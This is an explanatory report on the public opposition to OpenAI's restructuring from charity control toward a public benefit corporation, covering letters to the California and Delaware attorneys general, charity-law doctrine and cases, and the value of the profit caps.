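# Public opposition to OpenAI's for-profit restructuring

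## What did OpenAI want to change, and who could stop it?

OpenAI, the California company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. In December 2024 it announced a plan to remove its business from the charity's control so that it could raise money on the terms investors wanted. Former employees, AI researchers, law professors, California charities and labour leaders opposed the plan, as did two rivals, Meta and Elon Musk. Many of them wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the chief legal officers of the two states with authority over the charity. OpenAI revised the plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices, and completed it on 28 October 2025 with the charity still formally in control. OpenAI called the change a "recapitalization" and its critics called it a "conversion", so this report uses the neutral term "restructuring".

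### From charity to capped-profit company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI, Inc. as a Delaware nonprofit corporation in December 2015. Its original certificate of incorporation stated its purpose as funding "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence" for the public's benefit, and declared its property "irrevocably dedicated" to that purpose. The certificate appears in the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which a group of charities, foundations and labour leaders sent to California's attorney general. In April 2020 OpenAI amended the purpose, which is now "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Not for Private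 Gain* (2025), an open letter from former staff, scholars and AI researchers, bases its case on the amended purpose.

According to OpenAI (2024), donors gave the young charity $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk. That was far too little once researchers found that progress depended on ever larger amounts of computing power. In 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, and the board created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees could earn a return only up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in (the profit cap), and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. Under a hypothetical cap of ten times, someone who invested $1 million could receive at most $10 million. Investors also signed agreements accepting that the mission came before their returns.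 The subsidiary raised a little over $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

The hardest test of the nonprofit's control came in November 2023, when its board removed Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to quit, and Altman was back within days. OpenAI then added five independent directors and tightened its conflict-of-interest rules. Its lawyers later said the episode had made the nonprofit stronger, but the California petitioners took it as proof that people with a financial interest in the business could overrule the board meant to govern it.

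By 2024 the subsidiary needed far more capital, and investors disliked its unusual form. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, says that many declined to invest for that reason, and that those who did invest made the money conditional on a change of structure in the near term. *Not for Private Gain* quotes an April 2025 court filing in which OpenAI said some investors could drop funding commitments, or take their money back with interest, if it failed to "simplify its capital structure". OpenAI had an obvious interest in making the change look unavoidable, but conditions of that kind are real pressure. They do not establish, however, that investors needed the nonprofit to give up control rather than the profit caps.

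### Three versions of the plan

- 27 December 2024. OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company, which would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would hold ordinary shares in it, at a value determined by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff to do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.
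- 5 May 2025. The nonprofit would keep control of the PBC and also become a large shareholder. Ordinary stock would replace the capped returns. In announcing this, OpenAI (2025) credited conversations with civic leaders and with the two attorneys general.
- 27 and 28 October 2025. OpenAI accepted a set of conditions, chiefly about safety and the nonprofit's powers, and in return the two attorneys general agreed not to object. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the directors of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. It received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

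The May plan showed that OpenAI could offer ordinary stock and leave the nonprofit in charge, which the investors' conditions had left open. Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company after the October deal, slightly more than the Foundation, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. The Foundation's control of the board doesn't depend on the size of its stake, because it comes from a special class of shares that only the Foundation's own board can decide to give up.

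### The legal terms

Opponents and officials argued over all three versions in the vocabulary of charity law, and four terms carry most of the weight.

A charitable purpose is the aim written into a charity's founding documents. If those documents name cancer research, the directors cannot spend the money on a concert hall, even if the town wants one. For OpenAI, the question was therefore whether a richer foundation giving to hospitals and schools would serve the particular aim of making AGI benefit humanity, not simply whether it would do good.

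A charitable trust is the duty to use property only for the charitable purpose for which it was given or is held. Robert Carlson and Caitlin Calder, assistant attorneys general in Missouri and Connecticut, give the example of a trustee who takes money held for poor children's scholarships, which the trustee has no right to do (Carlson and Calder (2018), in *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets*). Charitable corporations are supervised in much the same way, although lawyers dispute how far trust rules apply to any particular gift. One issue in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was whether his early donations created an enforceable trust.

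Fiduciary duty is what a director owes to the organisation and those it serves. Carlson and Calder divide it into care (being informed before deciding), loyalty (putting the charity's interests before one's own) and obedience (following the law and the mission). For example, a food bank director who owns a warehouse may rent it to the food bank. But under the model statute that most states have adopted in some version, she must tell the rest of the board about her interest, the terms must be fair, and a majority of the directors with no stake must agree.

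A public benefit corporation (PBC) has shareholders and may distribute profits, but its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. A PBC that makes coats and names conservation as its benefit can buy a cleaner, more expensive fabric, but its directors still have to weigh the cost to shareholders. A charity's directors have no shareholders to consider. Not for Private Gain pointed out that under Delaware law only a PBC's shareholders can sue over how its directors strike the balance, while an attorney general can enforce the duties of a charity's directors on the public's behalf. The December 2024 plan would have moved the people developing AGI from the rules for charities to the rules for PBCs.

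### What the two attorneys general could do

Delaware had authority because OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation. The state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California had authority because its charity law covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI's charity does both. OpenAI registered to do business there in January 2016 and joined the attorney general's registry of charities in 2017. In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers chose not to argue about the law's reach, and in October OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which identifies it as a nonprofit the law covers.

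Both attorneys general began reviewing the restructuring before OpenAI announced it. Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, after press reports of the plan, and later hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine it. The Delaware Code's chapter on the *State Department of Justice* gives her a general power to subpoena witnesses and evidence, in addition to any common-law powers. In California, section 12588 of the Government Code lets the attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigate whether a charity is carrying out its stated purposes, question people under oath and make them produce documents. He started with a letter from a deputy on 6 December 2024, which gave OpenAI until 8 January to provide its restructuring plan, the value of its assets and an account of how it meant to transfer them, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To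 a For-Profit Company*.

The attorneys general could sue as well as ask questions. Section 12591 of California's Government Code lets the attorney general take a charity to court to make it comply with the law. Under section 12598, the state can recover its legal costs from the charity and from any individuals it sues, and can suspend or revoke a charity's registration. If the suit is frivolous, the court can make the state pay the charity's costs. Delaware's attorneys general have used their power to sue against large foundations. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), the attorney general and an administrator of Hughes's estate sued together to settle who should control the institute. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the attorney general joined members of the Kirby family in a suit against the directors of a family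 foundation. The court held that those who run a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose, and OpenAI's critics would often quote this passage.

An attorney general cannot run a charity, though. Courts generally defer to directors who act prudently and reasonably believe they are serving the organisation, even if they turn out to be wrong. An attorney general suing OpenAI would have had to prove more than a bad decision by its board, and OpenAI's lawyers maintained that it had broken no law.

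The offices therefore had good reason to bargain, and so did OpenAI. Both October documents record a decision not to object, which is less than an approval, but OpenAI badly needed it. Its investors had tied money to a prompt restructuring, and a lawsuit from either state could have delayed it for years. California can also enforce its agreement later, because any dispute over the terms goes to the Superior Court in San Francisco and neither side can end the agreement alone.

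### Why the public had to ask

Someone who thinks a charity is betraying its purpose usually cannot sue it. A private trust has named beneficiaries who can take a dishonest trustee to court, but a charity's beneficiary is the public at large, and no single member of the public has enough at stake for most courts to hear the case. The law therefore leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Some courts will now hear a person with a "special interest" in the charity, but they can be strict about who qualifies. In a case reprinted in CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, an online law textbook, a group of Yale's alumni donors and students, together with a donor's heir, sued the university. The trial court dismissed the suit for lack of standing (the right to bring a case), and the appeal court agreed.

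There are narrow ways around the rule. An attorney general can grant a private person "relator status", which is permission to sue in the state's name. Musk asked California for it, and the state refused. Someone without standing can also file an amicus brief, which offers arguments to the judge in somebody else's case. The advocacy group Encode asked to file one in Musk's lawsuit with its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024), and a group of former OpenAI employees did the same in April 2025. A judge may refuse the brief, and whoever files it has no say in how the case is run or settled. For nearly everyone else, writing to Bonta and Jennings was the practical way to affect the outcome.

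| Who | Main document | Date | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen, a consumer group | Letters to both attorneys general, reported by The Markup | After Altman's removal in November 2023 | Payment for control of OpenAI, made to a wholly separate nonprofit |
| Elon Musk | Federal lawsuit | August 2024 | A court order blocking the conversion |
| Meta | Letter to California's attorney general | 12 December 2024 | A halt to the conversion |
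| Encode | Proposed amicus brief in Musk's lawsuit | 27 December 2024 | The court's permission to present its arguments |
| California charities, foundations and labour leaders (the EyesOnOpenAI coalition) | *Petition for Attorney General Action* | 9 April 2025 | Transfer of the charitable assets to independent nonprofits |
| Former OpenAI employees | Proposed amicus brief in Musk's lawsuit | 11 April 2025 | Rejection of OpenAI's attempt to have claims dismissed |
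| Former staff, scholars and AI researchers | Not for Private Gain, open letter to both attorneys general | April 2025 | Continued control by the nonprofit |

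## What did researchers, former staff and law professors ask the attorneys general to do?

In Not for Private Gain, Page Hedley and his co-signers asked attorneys general Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings to question OpenAI's board and to keep the nonprofit in control, whatever price the business offered. Most public discussion of OpenAI's plan in early 2025 was about how much the nonprofit should receive for its stake in the business. Hedley, a lawyer who had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in 2017 and 2018, thought this was the wrong question. He gave that as one reason for writing to the attorneys general in the Lawfare podcast *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025).

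### Who wrote the letter and who signed it

According to journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, Hedley's main co-authors were Sunny Gandhi of Encode and Tyler Whitmer, founder of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Encode, which had offered a brief in Musk's lawsuit in December 2024, also describes its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as a lead author. They sent the letter to the two attorneys general on 17 April 2025. NBC DFW reported that they delivered it to OpenAI's board on the evening of 22 April. They published it the next day.

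The signatories are 35 people and two organisations, the Center for Humane Technology and the Tech Oversight Project. Ten of the people had worked at OpenAI, including Hedley, who is listed with the organisers rather than with the other former staff. Three signatories are Nobel laureates: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Eleven are scholars of law, economics or business, including Hart, Stiglitz and Michael Dorff of UCLA, who wrote a book on how to become a public benefit corporation (PBC). The signatories also include the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Margaret Mitchell, and people from groups working on child welfare, technology policy and Catholic social justice.

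Some press reports got the list of signers wrong. SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI staff and AI experts ask Attorneys General to block for-profit* (2025) named Yoshua Bengio, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda as signers and counted eleven OpenAI staff, four of them current employees. The list includes none of those three people and no current OpenAI employees. Goldman's *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (2025) counted nine former employees, leaving out Hedley.

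Five of the ten had also joined the former employees' brief in Musk's lawsuit earlier that month, but the letter was a separate effort. Hedley told the Associated Press, in *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*, that some signers supported Musk's case while others distrusted it because Musk runs a competing AI company. Hinton was glad to have a way to hold OpenAI to its mission that didn't involve Musk. There was also a practical reason to go to the attorneys general, whose right to sue was not in doubt. In March a judge had refused to block the restructuring immediately, largely because of doubts about Musk's right to sue, according to Booth in *OpenAI Wants to Go For-Profit. Experts Say Regulators Should Step In*.

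The signers objected that OpenAI had promised to meet a higher standard, had benefited from doing so, and now wanted to abandon the promise under the kind of pressure the promise was meant to withstand. They did not claim that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly.

### Thirteen questions

Bonta's office had already asked what OpenAI planned to do with its assets. The signers wanted the attorneys general to also find out why the board had agreed to the plan. Of their thirteen questions, four are about the board's reasons, two about directors' personal interests, and seven about how the new company would work.

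In May 2023 Altman told Congress that OpenAI's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission, citing nonprofit control, the profit caps and a mostly independent board. In one of their hardest questions to answer, the signers asked what had changed by September 2024 to turn these safeguards into obstacles. OpenAI could reply that competition had become far more expensive. Its lawyers later pointed out that Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion on AI in 2025 and Google $75 billion. That is a good argument for raising more money but not, by itself, for ending nonprofit control. The signers also asked which alternatives the board had considered.

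The signers also asked whether the board had formally approved a funding round that depended on the restructuring, and what it knew at the time. If the directors had accepted such terms, they had helped create the pressure that OpenAI was now citing as a reason to restructure. Investors in the $40 billion round led by SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, in March 2025 did set a condition that OpenAI restructure by the end of the year. If it missed the deadline, OpenAI stood to lose up to $10 billion according to NBC DFW, or $20 billion according to Booth.

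The questions about personal interests were which directors had taken part in the decision, what conflicts each had, and whether any would receive shares in the new company. Altman denied rumours that he would get a 7% stake. A director who expects shares from a transaction has a personal reason to vote for it, whether or not it benefits the charity.

In its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The signers asked whether OpenAI thought other leading AI companies shared its mission, and whether humanity would be in jeopardy if one of them built AGI first. If the rivals did share the mission, beating them was a weak reason to give up nonprofit control. If they didn't, OpenAI would have to explain why it wanted the same corporate form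 as two of them, Anthropic and Musk's xAI.

The signers also asked whether Microsoft, whose contract gave it no right to AGI, would gain one. They wanted the attorneys general to demand every internal OpenAI estimate of the profits above the caps. Those profits belonged to the nonprofit, so nobody could judge what it was giving up without knowing how much OpenAI expected them to be worth.

### A board able to refuse

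The signers' second request was to stop the December 2024 plan and preserve nonprofit control. They also wanted to keep the profit caps and the Charter's promise to assist another project, and to have AGI belong to the nonprofit or a similar body. But they thought the status quo was not enough, because the existing safeguards had not stopped management from trying to remove them.

They therefore asked for a stronger board. Any director found to have undermined the integrity of the restructuring decision should be removed. A majority of directors should have no direct or indirect personal interest in the business. OpenAI had already promised a majority of independent directors without shares in the company, but the word "indirect" would also cover a director whose other company profited from dealing with OpenAI, for example. The board should have its own staff and budget, because it oversaw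 thousands of employees and a business valued at $300 billion. It should include people with enough expertise to recognise when the business was departing from the mission. Management should regularly update the board on anything that might conflict with the mission, and answer directors' questions promptly and in detail.

The signers wanted the attorneys general to supervise these changes themselves or appoint an independent body to do so, which would probably have required a court order or OpenAI's consent. The proposals would have helped with directors' lack of information and conflicts of interest, but would have done less about the kind of staff revolt that defeated the board in November 2023.

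### What former staff knew

Former employees could describe how OpenAI's leaders had presented its Charter to staff. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, said in a statement quoted by NBC DFW that leaders repeatedly told employees OpenAI's primary duty was to humanity, and that they described this as a legally binding promise. His account is evidence against any suggestion that the Charter was only an aspiration, and it helps explain why people who had joined for the mission felt betrayed.

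Hedley worked at OpenAI while it was planning the move from a pure nonprofit to the capped-profit structure, so he could speak about the purpose of the safeguards. He told Frazier and colleagues that he and others had expected something like the 2024 plan. They thought that as the company got closer to AGI, the money and power at stake would tempt investors and staff to loosen the rules. On this account, the safeguards were designed to guard against the wish to remove them. However, he had left by the end of 2018 and said he could only speculate about the recent discussions. He also told the Associated Press that OpenAI was cutting corners on safety testing, but that criticism concerned years after he had left.

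The California charities had argued that employees who backed Altman in November 2023 had money at stake, and OpenAI's lawyers replied that there was no support for this "outrageous claim". In Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, another former employee, who had signed the staff letter supporting Altman, called the lawyers' account a lie. The company had been in the middle of a tender offer, a sale in which employees could cash in shares, and people stood to lose millions of dollars. The former employee recalled many conversations, on the company's messaging system and elsewhere, about how the crisis would affect the sale. This is one anonymous insider's account, and it doesn't show that money was everyone's motive.

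### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesperson answered the letter in a statement that several news outlets printed. The spokesperson promised that the nonprofit would become stronger and grow with the business, compared the planned PBC to xAI and to Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", and added that those companies do not support a nonprofit. The letter's organisers responded that none of the former OpenAI staff who signed worked at Anthropic, and Goldman added their correction to the story.

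The signers had asked who would control AGI, but the statement was about the nonprofit's wealth. They also didn't accept the comparison with rivals, which Gandhi told Booth was like asking why a conservation charity can't become a logging company when logging companies already exist.

### The follow-up letter of May 2025

On 5 May, twelve days after the letter became public, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Hedley, Whitmer, Calvin, Dorff and Whitmer's colleague Vivian Dong responded on 15 May with a second letter to Bonta and Jennings, an update to Not for Private Gain. They wrote that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction". They were encouraged that the board seemed willing to listen, and saw a way for OpenAI to give investors a simpler structure without demoting the mission. Hedley was more suspicious when he spoke to Frazier and colleagues.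 The Financial Times had reported in February that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Musk, and he guessed that OpenAI had repackaged this idea as a concession.

OpenAI had published few details, so the five signers examined what "control" would mean under Delaware law if OpenAI made no additional commitments. They concluded that it could mean very little.

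Their first concern was that the nonprofit would lose direct control of the business. At the time, it owned the entity that managed the business. Whitmer, a former litigator, gave an example in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)*. If the business was about to release a model that looked unsafe, the nonprofit's board could stop the release. As the controlling shareholder of a PBC, the nonprofit would normally only be able to elect directors and hope that they stopped it. According to press reports, OpenAI had not decided whether the nonprofit could dismiss those directors.

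The power to dismiss directors would not have solved the problem, because their duties would change as well. The existing business's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, while PBC directors have to balance the two. If the nonprofit fired directors for releasing a profitable but risky product, their replacements would have the same legal duty and face the same circumstances, so they might feel obliged to make the same decision. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Whitmer for 80,000 Hours, added that investors might sue directors who put the mission first.

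Enforcement would also suffer, because an attorney general can't make the nonprofit's board use powers it no longer has. That would leave enforcement to the PBC's large shareholders, and the five signers knew of no reported case in which shareholders had enforced a PBC's public benefit since Delaware created this type of company more than a decade earlier.

The May plan also openly removed the profit caps, after the December announcement had left unclear whether they would stay. The second letter's signers warned that removing the caps and changing who would own AGI could move extraordinary wealth and power from the public to investors. They argued these points only briefly and concentrated on the mission's legal priority, which they thought mattered most.

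They asked the attorneys general to require OpenAI to state in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that directors and officers owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter. OpenAI would also have to make that duty enforceable, either by giving the nonprofit at least the powers it already had, including the power to fire executives, or by creating other oversight as strong and independent as that of the attorneys general. The certificate would also have the advantage of being public. OpenAI had never published the operating agreement, so outsiders couldn't check exactly which powers the nonprofit stood to lose.

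OpenAI's lawyers settled one of these points in a letter to Bonta with the same date. The nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors. It could remove them at any time and for any reason, and a sale or a change of mission would need its consent. But the lawyers also confirmed that the directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Whitmer welcomed the power to remove directors, but told Obsolete that it was "a far cry" from direct control. SoftBank's finance chief had said on an earnings call that nothing had really changed from the company's point of view. That fits the critics' suspicion that the new control was weak. An investor who had always wanted ordinary shares and never minded who appointed the board would also say this.

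### The case for the restructuring

Gad Weiss, a fellow in law and business at New York University, gave the opposing view in the discussion with Hedley that Frazier and colleagues hosted. Most start-ups fail, so investors need very large returns from the few that succeed, and skilled employees expect shares that could make them rich. A nonprofit can't easily offer either. Weiss argued that if a conventional structure lets OpenAI compete better, the public may gain along with the investors, who often have commercial reasons to care about safety. Weiss also doubted that formal control had ever given the nonprofit as much power as critics thought. OpenAI depended on its investors and on Altman, so they would have influence over it regardless of its governing documents, as the board discovered in November 2023.

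Hedley agreed that the two sets of interests overlap a great deal. The existing structure already let the board raise money and sell products whenever that served the mission. It did not let the board favour investors when their interests conflicted with the public's, and he thought those were the cases the restructuring would change. He gave the example of a board that delays a release for two months to finish safety tests while investors want it out next week. Weiss's point about informal power is strong, but it also supports the case for a legal duty that someone else can enforce, because the public has more need of one if investors and a chief executive already have so much influence.

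Weiss's stronger objection was that the critics had judged the May plan by Delaware's default rules, although private companies routinely negotiate their own terms. The second letter was itself a request for such terms, and OpenAI eventually accepted some. Its October 2025 certificate puts the mission ahead of profit on safety and security, but not on other matters, as Whitmer explained in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*.

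## Can a charity sell its control over AGI development?

Hedley and his co-signers claimed that OpenAI's nonprofit could not lawfully give up control of the business at any price. Not all critics of the December 2024 plan went that far. The signers' argument in Not for Private Gain comes down to four premises:

1. The nonprofit's purpose is that AGI benefits humanity. Building AGI and raising money matter only as ways to achieve that.
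2. Control of a leading AI developer serves this purpose directly, because it lets the nonprofit decide how the company builds AGI and who benefits.
3. No sum of money could buy the nonprofit as much influence over AGI as it already has.
4. A charity's directors have no power to do something that clearly threatens its purpose.

If all four are true, selling control defeats the purpose at any price.

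The premise about the purpose is the easiest to defend. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on a podcast in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) points out that statements like this can count in court. Delaware's courts consider them only if the certificate of incorporation is ambiguous. California's courts also start with the certificate, but they look at a charity's informal declarations, its main activities and what it told the tax authorities as well, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Charitable Trust Doctrine*.

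The signers' argument has a weakness, because the certificate also lists "conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research" as one way of pursuing the purpose. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, quoted the clause in a 2025 article for ProMarket. A foundation that sold control and spent the proceeds on AI safety research would be doing something the certificate names. OpenAI instead proposed work in health care, education and science, which the signers could dismiss as good causes with little connection to AGI. But OpenAI could easily have added AI safety research to its offer, and the signers would then have had to rely on their claim that money can't buy equal influence. Their argument rests mainly on that claim, which depends more on the state of the AI industry than on the law.

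The signers illustrated this with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. They asked the attorneys general to imagine that a nonprofit with the mission of making nuclear technology safe and beneficial had sold control of the project to a company in 1943, two years before the bomb was finished, and spent the money on other charitable work. The nonprofit would have given up control just before the most important decisions, and charitable grants could not have made up for that. Altman had used the same comparison in May 2015, when he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

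The comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is. The US government funded the Manhattan Project, which had no American competitor. OpenAI has to raise its own money and has several rivals, so whoever controls it controls much less of the technology. The date is also a guess, though Altman helped the signers in January 2025 by predicting that someone would probably develop AGI during the current presidential term.

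### What the courts had decided

The signers took the premise about directors' powers from *Oberly v. Kirby*, the 1991 Delaware case about a family foundation. In 1985, shares in one company, Alleghany, made up 80% of the foundation's assets. Federal tax law discourages private foundations from controlling businesses, and the foundation had to sell nearly all its Alleghany shares by 1986 or pay a special tax. The directors swapped them for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. All four directors held large blocks of Alleghany stock, and one was the company's chairman, so they had a reason to favour Alleghany. Delaware's attorney general argued the foundation should have received more. The Delaware Supreme Court found the swap fair and let it stand.

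The attorney general lost the case, but critics of OpenAI often quoted it for what the court said about the limits on directors. The court held that any action posing a "palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals is ultra vires, meaning beyond its legal powers. In a footnote, the judges added that this applies even when directors with no personal stake approve the deal, although the attorney general would then have to prove the threat. But that situation wasn't before the court, and just before the passage about threats, the judges wrote that courts can't second-guess the wisdom of decisions that look valid on their face.

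The Kirby foundation was very different from OpenAI's nonprofit. It could support almost any religious, charitable, scientific, literary or educational cause. It held investments and gave away the profits, so the court reasoned that exchanging one portfolio for another of similar value didn't change its purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit had a specific purpose and pursued it mainly through the company it controlled. The court's reason for allowing the swap therefore doesn't apply to OpenAI, which helps the critics, but the decision isn't an example of a Delaware court stopping a charity from selling control of a business.

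California has a stricter rule, which comes from its Supreme Court's decision in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964). Since 1914, the college had trained osteopaths, fully licensed doctors whose training emphasized the muscles and skeleton and treatment by manipulation. In 1961 most of its 26 trustees voted to seek approval as a conventional medical school and to drop "osteopathic" from its name. Three trustees sued. The state's attorney general had already reviewed the changes and decided not to act, because he didn't think they would harm the public interest.

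The court called this test "clearly incorrect". A charity must use gifts for the purpose for which it received them, even if the new use would also be good for the public. The decision fits OpenAI's case better than *Oberly* does. Conventional medicine is much closer to osteopathy than school grants are to the governance of AGI, and the court still thought the change might be a breach of trust. But it decided only that the three trustees could sue and that their allegations, if true, would amount to a breach. The college also wasn't selling anything.

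OpenAI could also object that its donors gave less than $140 million, a tiny part of what the business is now worth. But California lawyers explain on Nonprofit Law Blog that the restriction can cover later revenue too, because a charity may be unable to separate that revenue from the gifts, or may have earned it only because the gifts provided the starting capital.

The two courts also disagreed about which body of law to use. The California judges wrote that the rules for charitable trusts ordinarily apply to charitable corporations. The Delaware judges applied corporate law, which they called "far more flexible", because the founder had chosen to set up a corporation. Delaware's rules were therefore more favorable to OpenAI than those of California, where the critics had their best precedent.

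### The six safeguards

To show what the nonprofit stood to lose, the signers listed six safeguards and compared OpenAI's existing structure with the December 2024 plan.

| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No |
| Leaders have a duty to advance the purpose, and the attorneys general can enforce it | Yes | No |
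| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Yes | Reportedly no |
| Most directors are independent | Yes | OpenAI had not said |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No, unless OpenAI made special arrangements |
| OpenAI will stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | Yes | OpenAI had not said |

Only the first two losses follow directly from the plan, because they come from the legal duties of a PBC's directors. Under its old structure, OpenAI had gone unusually far in putting the mission first. According to Chan Loui, it told investors in its agreements to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

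The entry on profit caps relied on press reports that recent investors had made their funding conditional on removing the caps. For the entry on AGI, the signers assumed that the company would own any AGI it built, as companies normally do. Under the old rules, the nonprofit could have offered people subsidised access to AGI or handed control of it to a government body. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were discussing an end to Microsoft's exclusion from AGI.

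OpenAI had not said whether it would keep independent directors or its promise to assist another project. In 2019 it had also promised that directors with a financial stake would not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The signers warned that the new company could repeat any of these promises and drop them later. The enforceable duty therefore matters more than the other five safeguards, which are much less secure if no one outside the company can hold its directors to them.

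OpenAI had once held a similar view. When someone asked Brockman online in 2019 why it hadn't become a PBC, he replied that it needed to "custom-write rules", and listed a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to become a PBC without announcing any of those rules.

The May 2025 plan changed little in the table. In their second letter, Not for Private Gain's organisers changed the first two entries from "no" to "no by default" and the entry on profit caps to a plain "no".

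### What the profit caps were worth

The nonprofit had a claim on OpenAI's money as well as control over its decisions. Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* treats nonprofit control and profit caps as parts of one design, which distributes power and cash so that the public interest comes first. A payment can, at least in principle, make up for lost cash, so examining the caps is a useful way to see what a fair exchange would involve.

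If investors and employees held capped claims worth a hypothetical $1 trillion in total, OpenAI would pay those claims first, and everything above them would go to the nonprofit. With ordinary shares, the nonprofit instead holds 26%, the stake it received in October 2025.

| Total payouts | Nonprofit's residual under the caps | Nonprofit's 26% share |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
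| $1.35 trillion | about $350 billion | about $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

If total payouts are *T* trillion dollars, the nonprofit gets *T* − 1 under the caps and 0.26*T* from the shares. The two are equal when 0.74*T* = 1, or *T* is about 1.35. Below that, the nonprofit gets more from the shares, and above it, the nonprofit gets more under the caps, by a margin that grows with *T*.

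The nonprofit would have had to choose without knowing the total. If only the $1 trillion and $10 trillion outcomes were possible, the caps would be worth more on average once the chance of the larger one passed about 4%. OpenAI anticipated outcomes of that kind in 2019, when it said that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees.

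The example leaves out the nonprofit's warrant for more shares, which would narrow the gap in the best outcomes. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, according to 80,000 Hours. The example also leaves out a capped stake that the nonprofit received in 2019, which would have paid it something even in the poorer outcomes, and any new shares that later dilute the 26%.

OpenAI could answer that the totals aren't fixed, since investors who dislike caps will put in less money, so the company will earn less. This is a fair point about modest outcomes, but for the largest outcome in the table, a 26% share would be worth $9 trillion only if OpenAI paid out almost $35 trillion in total instead of $10 trillion.

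Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that when OpenAI as a whole was worth $157 billion, valuation experts couldn't say whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. This was partly because outsiders didn't know exactly what the nonprofit owned.

The signers also objected to what the nonprofit would be paid. OpenAI said its plan would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history, but the nonprofit would have received its shares in exchange for the financial interest it already had. As OpenAI described the deal, the shares included no compensation for control, so the nonprofit might have given it up for nothing.

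### The competitive-necessity defence

OpenAI's main answer, set out in its lawyers' May 2025 letter to Bonta, was that it had to change to keep up. Training GPT-3, the language model released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as training GPT-1 two years earlier. Musk's xAI had raised over $12 billion, and rivals were offering researchers lucrative pay. If OpenAI couldn't compete, the lawyers warned, AGI might end up with a few powerful people and companies that had no charitable mission. By then OpenAI had agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, so the lawyers were defending the switch to ordinary shares. But OpenAI had made much the same case for the original plan in an April court filing.

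The nonprofit's influence depends on OpenAI being a leading developer, which is a serious objection to the idea that its control is priceless. If the company ran short of money, the nonprofit could still veto the release of its models, but the veto would matter little if Google or xAI had already released better ones. OpenAI's 2018 Charter also stated that the organisation had to be at the cutting edge to influence AGI's effect on society.

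The signers replied that OpenAI was assuming the world would be better off if it won, and they gave reasons to doubt this. OpenAI had reportedly failed to give its safety team the 20% of computing power it had promised, and had privately lobbied to weaken European AI rules while supporting regulation in public. OpenAI's legal duty to put humanity first set it apart from its rivals, so a charity that sold this duty to help the company win would also be giving up its best reason for wanting the company to win.

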